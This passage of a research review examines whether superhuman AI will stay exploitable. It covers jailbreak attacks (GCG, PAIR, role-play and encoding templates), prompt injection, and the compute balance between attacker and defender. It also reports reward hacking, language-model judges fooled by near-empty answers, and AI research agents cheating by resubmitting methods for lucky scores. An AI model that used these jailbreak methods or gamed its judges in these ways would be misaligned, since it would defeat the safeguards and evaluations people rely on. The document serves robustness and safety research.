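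Every slope that Howe and colleagues measured was below 1, at every model size. They do not print the values, but if $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the defence compute would increase the compute needed for the attack by about 41%, because $2^{0.5}\approx1.41$. The defender would need a hundred times the compute to make the attack require ten times as much. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

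Attacks can take more compute than defence even when the slope is below 1, because the defender trains once and the attacker's figure covers only a single text. On the spam task, an attack using one millionth of a Pythia model's original training compute worked half the time. After adversarial training that used one hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, the same attack worked less than 10% of the time. Attacking one email therefore took a tenth as much compute as the whole defence. A spammer with a million emails to send would need 100,000 times the defence's compute, unless the same string worked on many of them. Someone who needs a model's help with one weapon might need only one successful attack.

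### The shift that favours defenders

The height of the line, $k$, matters as well as its slope. As models grew, the lines on the spam graph moved up and to the left, so attackers needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. If that continues, large enough models will take more compute to attack than to defend, even if every slope stays below 1. Howe and colleagues regard this as the more important trend in the long run.

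Part of the rise in attack compute comes from model size alone, because the attacker has to run the larger model at every step. The defender's training needs more compute for the same reason. If a model ten times as large needed the same number of attack steps and training rounds, compute for both would rise tenfold and neither side would gain. The shift in the defender's favour is the extent to which attack compute grows faster than training compute.

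Howe and colleagues do not estimate how large a model would have to be for defence to win, and their data would hardly support an estimate. The clearest evidence that size helps defence comes from the Pythia models. Even before any defence was added, the larger ones took more attack steps to break. Undefended Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps, and after adversarial training they differed less by size than the Pythia models did. Howe and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Qwen2.5's developers trained even the small models on text written by larger ones. If so, modern training methods may reduce the benefit of size. The adversarial training experiments on Qwen2.5 also covered little more than a tenfold range of sizes, up to 7 billion parameters. The trend is a reason to repeat the experiment on larger models, but it is not yet a sound basis for predicting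 the results.

### Scaling laws for image classifiers

Researchers can extrapolate with more confidence for small images, because they can train hundreds of networks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did so on CIFAR-10, with the standard limit of 8/255 and synthetic training images from several generators. For a network with $N$ parameters trained on $M$ images of ideal quality, one of their formulas predicts a loss of

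$$L=\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{M^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become.

The formula helped Bartoldson and colleagues see that the previous best method used too large a network and too few images for its training compute. With the same compute, they beat it by about one percentage point using a network less than a third of the size. Their largest network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time but slightly below the current best.

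Their forecast for scaling alone is much less hopeful. Robust accuracy at sorting tiny images into ten classes would rise slowly and level off at about 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the compute used for their best network.

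The predicted ceiling of 90% may partly reflect a flaw in the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the best network. Average human accuracy would be about 90.5%, assuming that people would get all the other pictures right. The attack had turned some pictures into a clear image of the wrong animal and left others unrecognisable. The team judged 727 of them invalid. Without those, the network scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%. The human figure is generous because the attack targeted the network, not people, but the correction makes the network's remaining gap smaller than it appears on the leaderboard.

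The law also applies only to the training methods used to derive it. On ImageNet, a better recipe at a larger scale produced a bigger gain. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, cite a network with about a billion parameters, adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples, that reached 71% robust accuracy at 4/255, about nine points more than the best model on the public leaderboard. Adversarial training still improves with scale, but nothing in these results suggests that it will reach human robustness with a practical amount of compute.

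### Counting the cost of a jailbreak

Most jailbreak tests count attempts, but one attempt can take hundreds of times as much computation as another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead measured the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations. They borrowed the idea from classical security, where a system's work factor is the effort needed to break it.

One study compared three attacks on chat models: GCG, PAIR and a template attack. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the harmful request after each refusal. The template attack picks at random from eight stock disguises for the request, such as role-play or an encoded message. The table gives the attacks' results on Qwen2.5 models, with compute per request in trillions of operations.

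| Attack | Measure | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Cost of reaching 50% success | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| | Success within ten steps | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| PAIR | Cost of reaching 50% success | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| | Success within ten steps | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Template | Cost of reaching 50% success | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| | Success within ten steps | 99% | 98% | 94% |

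From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed for GCG rises 20-fold, while the compute for the template attack rises only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little. Much of that contrast comes from how they count compute. Each GCG step runs the target model about 130 times, so a step against a model 15 times as large takes about 15 times as much compute. Extra steps therefore account for a factor of only about 1.3 in the 20-fold rise. The total for the template attack includes a separate judge model with 8 billion parameters, which uses about the same compute whatever the target's size.

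The success rates are a fairer comparison, and they support the same conclusion more weakly. GCG succeeds noticeably less often against the larger models, while the stock disguise templates still work on 94% of requests. An attacker will normally choose whichever method takes the least effort, so protection against the templates matters most. Ten steps is also very few for GCG, which Howe and colleagues ran for up to 128.

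Training stages made at least as much difference as size. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, released a version from each stage of its training, all the same size. The template attack worked on every request before any chat training, on 50% after the model had learned from example conversations, on 67% after training on people's preferences between answers, and on 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last two stages, which developers use to improve a model's answers, undid most of the protection gained from the example conversations.

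Targeted safety training could also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The developers had trained this version on adversarial prompts in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

### Attackers less capable than their targets

Human attackers will be less capable than a superhuman system at the things it does best, so it matters whether an attacker has to be as capable as its target. For some attacks it evidently doesn't, because they depend on access and compute rather than skill. GCG is a short program with no understanding of language, and the adversary that beat KataGo loses to beginners.

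Attacks in plain language may depend more on skill, since the attacker has to disguise a request well enough to fool the target. In PAIR, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rewrote the requests. Within ten attempts, it succeeded on 99% of requests against a target one-fourteenth its size and on 97% against a copy of itself. Losing its size advantage made little difference to those rates, though reaching 50% success took about 2.5 times as much compute. In tests by Zaremba and colleagues, a smaller model regularly found rewordings of harmful requests that worked against OpenAI's reasoning models. Those results overstate its success, because some of the reworded requests were harmless enough for a model to answer.

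A weak attacker can also develop attacks on a weak model and then use them on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG strings on an open model and used them on Qwen3-8B, treating its weights as secret. The strings worked on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so further computation on the first model did not help. The paper identifies that model as Qwen2.5-0.5B in its results but as one with 8 billion parameters in its description of the method, so the difference in size between the two models is uncertain.

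These experiments show that an attacker can succeed against a more capable target. But none of them tests a range of attackers against a range of targets, so they don't show how large the gap in capability can become before attacks in plain language stop working. Attackers will also be able to use their own AI systems, and then the relevant gap is between the best system they can get and the one they are attacking.

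### Longer reasoning as a defence

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and letting it write more is another way to turn compute into robustness. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and, in the text experiments, gave the models no special instructions about attacks.

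In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. One attack filled the space with worked examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number of them, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases the success rate rose before it fell, because the model needs some reasoning to work out an answer such as seven times the right one.

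More reasoning also cut the success rate of instructions planted in web pages to zero in most settings. This approach is promising compared with adversarial training because the defender does not have to know what the attack will look like, and because longer reasoning generally improves ordinary performance, so the added robustness does not reduce accuracy. However, it uses more compute on every request, including harmless ones.

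Extra reasoning helped less where the rules were unclear. It gave little protection against an automated attacker that reworded harmful requests, typically by removing the stated bad intention and asking for the same information for general educational purposes, which the model's policy might allow.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five levels of reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one level worked 36% of the time when reused at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning made attacks harder, but they still succeeded at every level. Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini easier to fool by making it reason less, although a monitor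 could detect the unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" and let it continue. Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to about 75%, which confirms the effect outside OpenAI. But cutting the failures by a factor of 2.6 took 160 times as much reasoning, and the planted instructions came from a fixed dataset, so nobody had adapted them to the model. Wu and colleagues found no clear gain on openly harmful requests.

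Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can be harmful if an attacker can read it, because each extra token is another chance to reveal something the attacker wants. If that chance is 0.01% per token, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In the experiments, injected content appeared in one 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning in about 10% of cases at first, and in over 80% as the limit on reasoning length rose. The harm depends on the attacker's aim, since someone after a secret key succeeds as soon as the key appears, while someone trying to change the final answer may gain nothing. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, but Wu and colleagues point out that a model that uses tools while reasoning can do damage before it reaches an answer.

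Reasoning helps less against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that images designed to fool another company's model also fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning reported. They argue that a model can resist an attack by reasoning only if it perceives the input well enough to follow its instructions. An undefended vision-language model may misread the image and then reason from that mistake.

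To test this, the researchers compared three related vision-language models: one with no adversarial training, one with some, and one with a great deal. Each picture had an insulting message written on it, and the attacker altered the pixels to make the model repeat the message. In half the tests, the prompt told the model to ignore any text in the picture. After 300 steps of the attack, the attacker's loss on the most robust model was 12.4 without this instruction and 21.1 with it, which means the instruction made the model much less likely to repeat the message. The instruction made almost no difference to the model with some adversarial training, and the attack on the model with none succeeded despite it.

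McDonald and colleagues got a similar result with a reasoning model of about 20 billion parameters. Extra reasoning added little robustness until they adversarially retrained the part of the model that processes images. Reasoning therefore seems to add to the robustness from training but not replace it. This makes it a weaker answer to premise 4 than the first results suggested, because slow and expensive adversarial training still has to come first, at least for images.

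### From small models to frontier systems

Some of these findings probably carry over to the most advanced systems. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with attack compute in both model families they tested and under different attacks, and it is hard to see why that would stop at a particular model size. Training aimed at robustness also mattered more than model size. This fits results from commercial models, where targeted safeguards account for most of the increase in the hours experts need to find a jailbreak.

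The slopes are much less likely to carry over to frontier systems. They come mostly from experiments on classifiers attacked with short strings of tokens, where adversarial training was the only defence and the attacker had the weights. The developer of a closed model can also hide the weights, add filters, and suspend accounts, which make attacks harder but aren't counted in $C_D$. Attackers, in turn, can switch to a different type of attack, and even a small change in the string's position defeated the training at every model size. The developer's extra defences make the measured slopes too pessimistic about frontier systems, while the attacker's extra options make them too optimistic, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

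These measurements do not overturn premise 4, in large part because there is so little data. The most favourable trend is that the balance shifts towards the defender as models get larger, but the evidence for it comes from small models and a few text classification tasks. The experiments would give much the same results whether attackers or defenders eventually win. If a developer repeated them on a family of frontier models, with its usual safeguards switched on and attackers free to adapt, the results could overturn the premise. Ehghaghi and colleagues list closed frontier models and adaptive attacks as future work.

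## Whether the problem is solved before superhuman systems, after them, or never

Premise 5 is that general superhuman systems will probably be exploitable when developers first build them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives a 20% chance that someone solves robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that someone solves it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever does. Only an early solution would make premise 5 false, so these estimates give it an 80% chance of being true. If transformative AI does arrive first, the chance of a later solution is 56% (45 out of 80).

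The numbers are personal judgements from March 2023. They cover only exploitation that could cause a catastrophe, so the chance of preventing all less serious exploitation in time must be even lower.

### A solution before transformative AI

Gleave sees two ways the problem could be solved. Somebody might discover an algorithm that makes systems much more robust, or robustness might improve gradually as systems become more capable. Discoveries are hard to predict, though he expects researchers have already tried the easiest ideas.

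Greater capability often improves robustness. Gleave notes that image classifiers are more robust if they first train on a large general dataset. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites similar gains from larger training sets and from training on several tasks at once. Developers could also build a system more capable than a job requires and trade the extra capability for robustness. The best defended ImageNet model of 2024 did about as well on attacked images as AlexNet did on clean ones in 2012, which suggests that this approach could take a long time.

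The more ambitious argument is that current failures are a kind of incompetence, and that real understanding would remove them before AI could transform the economy. Gleave points out that KataGo struggles with positions that need careful counting, and is more surprised that such a flawed program beats people than that someone can exploit it.

The results from Go count against this argument. KataGo was superhuman and still misjudged rings of stones, and the transformer became more vulnerable to the original attack as it grew stronger at ordinary Go. If neither program really understood Go, as a defender of the argument could reply, then "understanding" must mean more than superhuman performance, and AI could transform the economy without it. Companies already sell language models that attackers can jailbreak, because the models are useful enough to justify the losses.

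Adversarial training does not seem to produce a human-like understanding of images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes 1,008 generated pictures on which pairs of defended ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' labels. Seventeen other defended classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

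If transformative AI arrives soon, researchers may also not have time to solve robustness first. Gleave thought they were unlikely to solve it within a decade, given how little they had achieved in the previous one. From late 2020 to 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 2.5 points a year. At that rate, even on this simple test, models would need about six more years to reach the roughly 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people.

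Language models offer more hope. The UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes to break one model and seven hours to break another released six months later. Two more increases by the same factor would raise the time to about 12,000 hours, or more than a year of continuous work. However, the Institute's experts often still broke GPT-5.6 within hours. A solution before superhuman systems is therefore possible, but if those systems arrive as soon as short forecasts predict, robustness would have to improve much faster than it generally has.

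### A solution afterwards

People do not yet lose large sums to attacks on AI systems. Once much of the world's output depends on these systems, Gleave expects spending on robustness to match all of today's spending on information security, or even a country's defence budget. AI systems could also do much of the research on robustness, making it cheaper and faster.

AI systems can already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to reduce ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each proposal got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores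 to improve their next proposals. The jailbreak benchmarks disguised harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, role-play and rewording. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents outscored the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 per agent per hour, a team of five cost roughly $130 in model use, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

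A weaker system can evidently do useful defensive work on a stronger one. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

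But these tests did not include an attacker who studied the finished defence and adapted to it. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against fixed attacks. The experiment shows that AI can quickly improve a defence against known attacks, but not that it can find one that lasts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for failures that researchers can already measure. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposals, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

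Attackers can use automated research too, and it may suit them better than it suits defenders. An agent searching for a jailbreak can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and it may need only one success. An agent building a defence has to prepare for attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the defence's test scores are only as informative as the attacks used in the test. OpenAI's GPT-Red is an early example of an automated attacker.

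Developers have advantages too, because they usually have the most capable models first and can run automated attacks in private, then fix the weaknesses they find before release. Chen and colleagues measured only what defenders gain. To learn which side gains more, researchers would have to give attackers and defenders the same agents and budget, then let the attackers go last.

### The analogy with cryptography

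Even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally, defenders could win if some defence is hard to find but almost impossible to break. Gleave's example is cryptography, where codebreakers kept winning until modern ciphers stopped them.

Attacking a modern cipher takes far more work than defending it. If a key has $n$ bits, an attacker who tries every key needs up to $2^n$ attempts, while the user's work grows only slightly as the key gets longer. The Data Encryption Standard had a 56-bit key, which allows about $7\times10^{16}$ possibilities, few enough for a machine to search by 1999. Its successor's shortest key has 128 bits and allows about $5\times10^{21}$ times as many. In adversarial training of language models, by contrast, the attacker's work has grown more slowly than the defender's.

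A long key protects a cipher only if no attack is much faster than trying every key. Cryptographers can search for such attacks because the security a cipher must provide is precisely defined. Roughly, an attacker without the key should be unable to distinguish the cipher's output from random output, even after choosing many of the messages. Everyone can agree on whether an attack breaks a cipher by that standard, and experts can study the same cipher for decades. Encryption also does not require understanding the messages.

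Nobody has a comparable specification for "behave well". Whether a model should answer a question about a virus depends on who is asking and what they plan to do, and experts may disagree even when they know both. Certified defences come closest, but they prove only that small changes to an image will not alter its label. The analogy is therefore weak evidence that anyone will secure all of an AI system's behaviour.

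It is more useful for specific dangerous actions. A company could require digital signatures from two people before its software makes a large payment. An attacker who completely fooled the AI system would still lack the signatures. The requirement protects only against actions the company has listed in advance, not against harmful advice. The attacker could also try to persuade the two people to sign.

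### No solution at all

The same advances in machine learning tend to improve both attack and defence. Gleave would be surprised if the systems of 2040 fell to attacks from 2020, but he finds it plausible that they would fall to attacks invented in between. Without evidence that either side is improving faster, he thinks it natural to assume that the balance between them will stay constant.

Veerabadran and colleagues cite a mathematical argument by Ford and others that applies to people as well as machines. Suppose somebody adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value of an image, and a classifier gets a share $p$ of the noisy images wrong, where $p$ is below one half. Then at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance

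$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$$

of an image that the classifier gets wrong. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $p=1\%$, $r$ is 0.23, while the noise itself typically moves an ImageNet image a distance of about 39. Cutting the error rate to one in a billion raises $r$ only to 0.60, which is still too small a change to see if it is spread over the whole image. Very good average-case performance therefore leaves errors close by. People sometimes misread noisy images, so they should have such errors too. The argument does not show that an attacker could find them.

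#### People as the test case

People have general intelligence, and they evolved among others who tried to deceive them. If they are still exploitable, general intelligence is not enough to make a system robust.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether images altered to fool networks also influence people. They made two versions of a photograph of, for example, an omelette, one altered so that networks would classify it as a cat and the other so that they would classify it as a truck. With no time limit, people chose which version looked more like a cat, or which looked more like a truck. When no colour value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 256, they chose the version altered towards the category they were asked about 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable difference from the 50% expected by chance. A network that had not been used to design the changes chose that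 version 85.3% of the time. When people only had to say what a single picture showed, they made few mistakes even with changes of up to 16 levels.

Researchers disagree about how similarly people and neural networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict how a machine will label many of these images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of that agreement to educated guesses based on colours and the available labels, and reports that agreement fell to near chance under tighter controls.

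Larger changes to an image can alter what people report seeing. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that changes designed with adversarially trained networks pushed people's answers towards a chosen category, while changes designed with ordinary networks did not. Some of these changes had an $\ell_2$ length of 30, about five times the maximum in the standard ImageNet test for images of the usual size. This suggests that as networks become more like human vision, attackers may be able to use them to design better attacks on people.

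Conversation gives an attacker more ways to influence someone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The study recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

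Changing one's mind in response to good evidence is not a vulnerability, but people in the study could barely tell when their partner was making false claims, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. The AI systems seem to have won mainly by making more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI systems' influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

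These effects are mild compared with KataGo losing 97% of its games. Gleave gives the more extreme example of people who have lost their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives to cults. So general intelligence does not make people immune to manipulation, though people resist small image changes much better than networks do.

Some of people's resistance to adversarial attacks may come from their circumstances rather than their intelligence. An attacker can copy a model whose weights are public and try a million messages on the copy before approaching the original, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Important human decisions also often need several people, who are unlikely to share exactly the same weakness, whereas copies of a model have the same weaknesses. An AI system as inherently robust as a person could therefore still be easier to exploit in practice.

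A system that never becomes fully robust might still learn from each attack quickly enough to prevent serious harm, which would count as a solution under Gleave's definition. But if it learns from its users, attackers can influence its training and could teach it new weaknesses.

### Games that computers can play robustly

For some tasks, robustness is clearly possible. In noughts and crosses, the minimax algorithm gives each finished game a value of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works backwards. If $s'$ ranges over the positions that one move can reach from $s$,

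$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\max_{s'}V(s') & \text{on the program's turn,}\\ \min_{s'}V(s') & \text{on the opponent's turn.}\end{cases}$$

There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares of a tic-tac-toe board, so a computer can check them all. A program that always picks the move with the highest value has zero exploitability, meaning that it never loses, even to an opponent who has read its code.

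Poker is harder because players cannot see each other's cards, so a good strategy has to include some randomness. Programs can still come very close to an equilibrium in small versions, and Caen and colleagues achieved this in Leduc hold'em. Even in two-player Texas hold'em, there are only about 1.6 million ways to deal the two private hands, few enough for a computer to store.

Fog of War chess shows how quickly this approach becomes harder. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that a standard equilibrium method can have to consider as many as $10^{18}$ positions. Their program, Obscuro, instead tracks only the positions consistent with what it has observed, usually a million or fewer, and samples a few hundred of them. It builds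 a tree of possible continuations from this sample, computes an approximate equilibrium for the tree, and keeps extending the tree until time runs out.

Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human, who had a night to study the first ten before playing the rest. But Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that their shortcuts do not always preserve the game-theoretic guarantees. None of the matches they describe used an opponent trained solely to beat Obscuro, so the results show average-case strength, as KataGo's did before 2022. Obscuro randomizes among at most three moves, and it scored 70.2% against a version without this limit. But the limit may also make Obscuro more predictable, which an adversary could exploit.

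The guarantee against exploitation in noughts and crosses or poker mostly does not carry over to an AI assistant. An equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent in a two-player game with a fixed stake and known rules. An assistant deals with many people whose interests partly overlap, and nobody can list everything they might do. Its designer also cannot define success exactly, as the designer of a poker program can. These games show that a system need not be exploitable, but they give little reason to expect a solution for general systems.

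### What would favour each outcome

An early solution would look more likely if a superhuman program in a complex game withstood a newly trained adversary with a large budget. KataGo's larger networks and Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained much like AlphaZero, are obvious programs to test. For language models, the best sign would be if experts with the UK Institute's level of access tried for months to find a universal jailbreak and failed. The evidence would be stronger if they also failed on subjects the developer had not specially protected, because that would suggest that robustness extended beyond targeted repairs.

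A contest between automated attackers and defenders would be the best test of whether a solution is likely to come after superhuman systems. If successful attacks took more and more resources relative to defence as the agents improved, even when the attackers moved last, that would support Gleave's hope that powerful AI will help solve the problem. A precise specification for a broad class of dangerous behaviour would also support that hope, if there were a practical way to prove that a trained model meets the specification.

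Past failures cannot prove that the problem will never be solved, but that conclusion would become more plausible if spending on defence rose to the level Gleave expects and attackers still broke each new defence for about the same fraction of its cost. Evidence that AI can reliably manipulate people who are well prepared and have time to reflect would also support this conclusion, because it would suggest that general intelligence offers little protection against a more capable adversary.

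## AI systems that train or check other AI systems

Premise 6 is that exploitable systems can contribute to catastrophe. Developers often use one AI system (the helper) to train or check another (the main system) that they plan to deploy. Gleave worries most that the main system will learn to exploit the helper and become misaligned, which could happen even if nobody intends an attack.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

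Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each answer. If it gives two answers scores of $\hat r(y_1)$ and $\hat r(y_2)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat r(y_2)-\hat r(y_1)}},$$

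so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's answers score higher. The reward model replaces human judges at this stage because people could not read so many answers.

Every reward model makes mistakes, so its score for an answer $y$ is $\hat r(y)=r(y)+e(y)$, where $r$ is the answer's true quality and $e$ is the error. Training makes high-scoring answers more common whether the score comes from $r$ or from $e$. Training is therefore a search much like an attack on an image classifier, but it changes the chatbot's weights instead of an image's pixels. Researchers call it reward hacking when the chatbot learns to give answers that score well because of $e$, which can happen without any intention to deceive.

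Some errors do little harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if the errors were random noise, unrelated to quality but just as variable, about half of any gain in score would be real, so true quality would still rise, but more slowly than the score. Errors do more harm when training pushes answers outside the range that the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in all the human comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The chatbot will then keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

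### True reward rises and then falls

Measuring this effect with human judges would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers to score highly on a small model and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

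The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. A standard measure of how far this moves the chatbot's behaviour from its starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, true reward follows

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

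Here $\alpha$ is how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. The table shows an example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$.

| Answers to choose from, $n$ | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

True reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2.5$ and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. A developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted their results up to 60,000.

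Best-of-$n$ sampling causes only a slow decline because it chooses among answers the chatbot would already write. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot at every step, so it can move the chatbot much further from where it started. With reinforcement learning, true reward follows a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, which also rises and then falls.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, and a larger chatbot did not make it worse. True reward peaked at almost the same divergence for chatbots with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between true reward and the reward model's score was about the same. This is some evidence that more capable main systems will not automatically exploit their helpers more. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that neither chatbot was capable enough to manipulate a reward model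 deliberately. The result may not hold for future systems that are.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use general language models as judges, for example to decide whether an answer is correct. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges nearly empty answers, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and some judges accepted them as correct up to 80% of the time. Newly trained judges resisted these tricks much better. *HARVE* (2026) reports that all eight reward models it examined failed severely on some kinds of hacked answer, and describes a way to reduce these failures by editing a few of a model's weights.

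A model in training may never find a particular flaw in its judge, however serious. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a model will exploit first by multiplying how often the untrained model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If the judge accepts a bad pattern 90% of the time but the model writes it only once in 100,000 answers, training will rarely reward it. A pattern the judge accepts only 30% of the time, but the model writes once in 1,000 answers, earns undeserved reward about 33 times as often. In all 12 training runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Developers could use this method to find likely loopholes before training, but Lyu and colleagues had planted the patterns themselves, so they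 knew what to look for.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems, with their answers judged by language models that could not see the correct ones. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for a small model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In one typical wrong answer, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy did not fall.

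Across model families, though, a judge's size did not reliably predict how many wrong answers it accepted. After training, one 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 47% of the small model's wrong answers, and another of the same size accepted 89%. Nearly all the judges were larger than the models they judged, and the one smaller judge was about as good at the problems as the model it judged. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when the main system is much more capable than its helper, the situation that matters most for superhuman systems.

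A judge's mistakes can also affect a model's answers to questions that were not in the training set. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know" when unsure. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained model then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten most of the answers.

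With a more lenient grader, changing only those 12 verdicts, in a training set of 750 questions, was enough to raise the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The loss did not show in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate. By contrast, when a judge accepted isolated wrong answers, the model mostly memorised them, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Occasional mistakes by a helper may therefore do little damage, but a consistent mistake about one kind of case can change behaviour well beyond the training examples.

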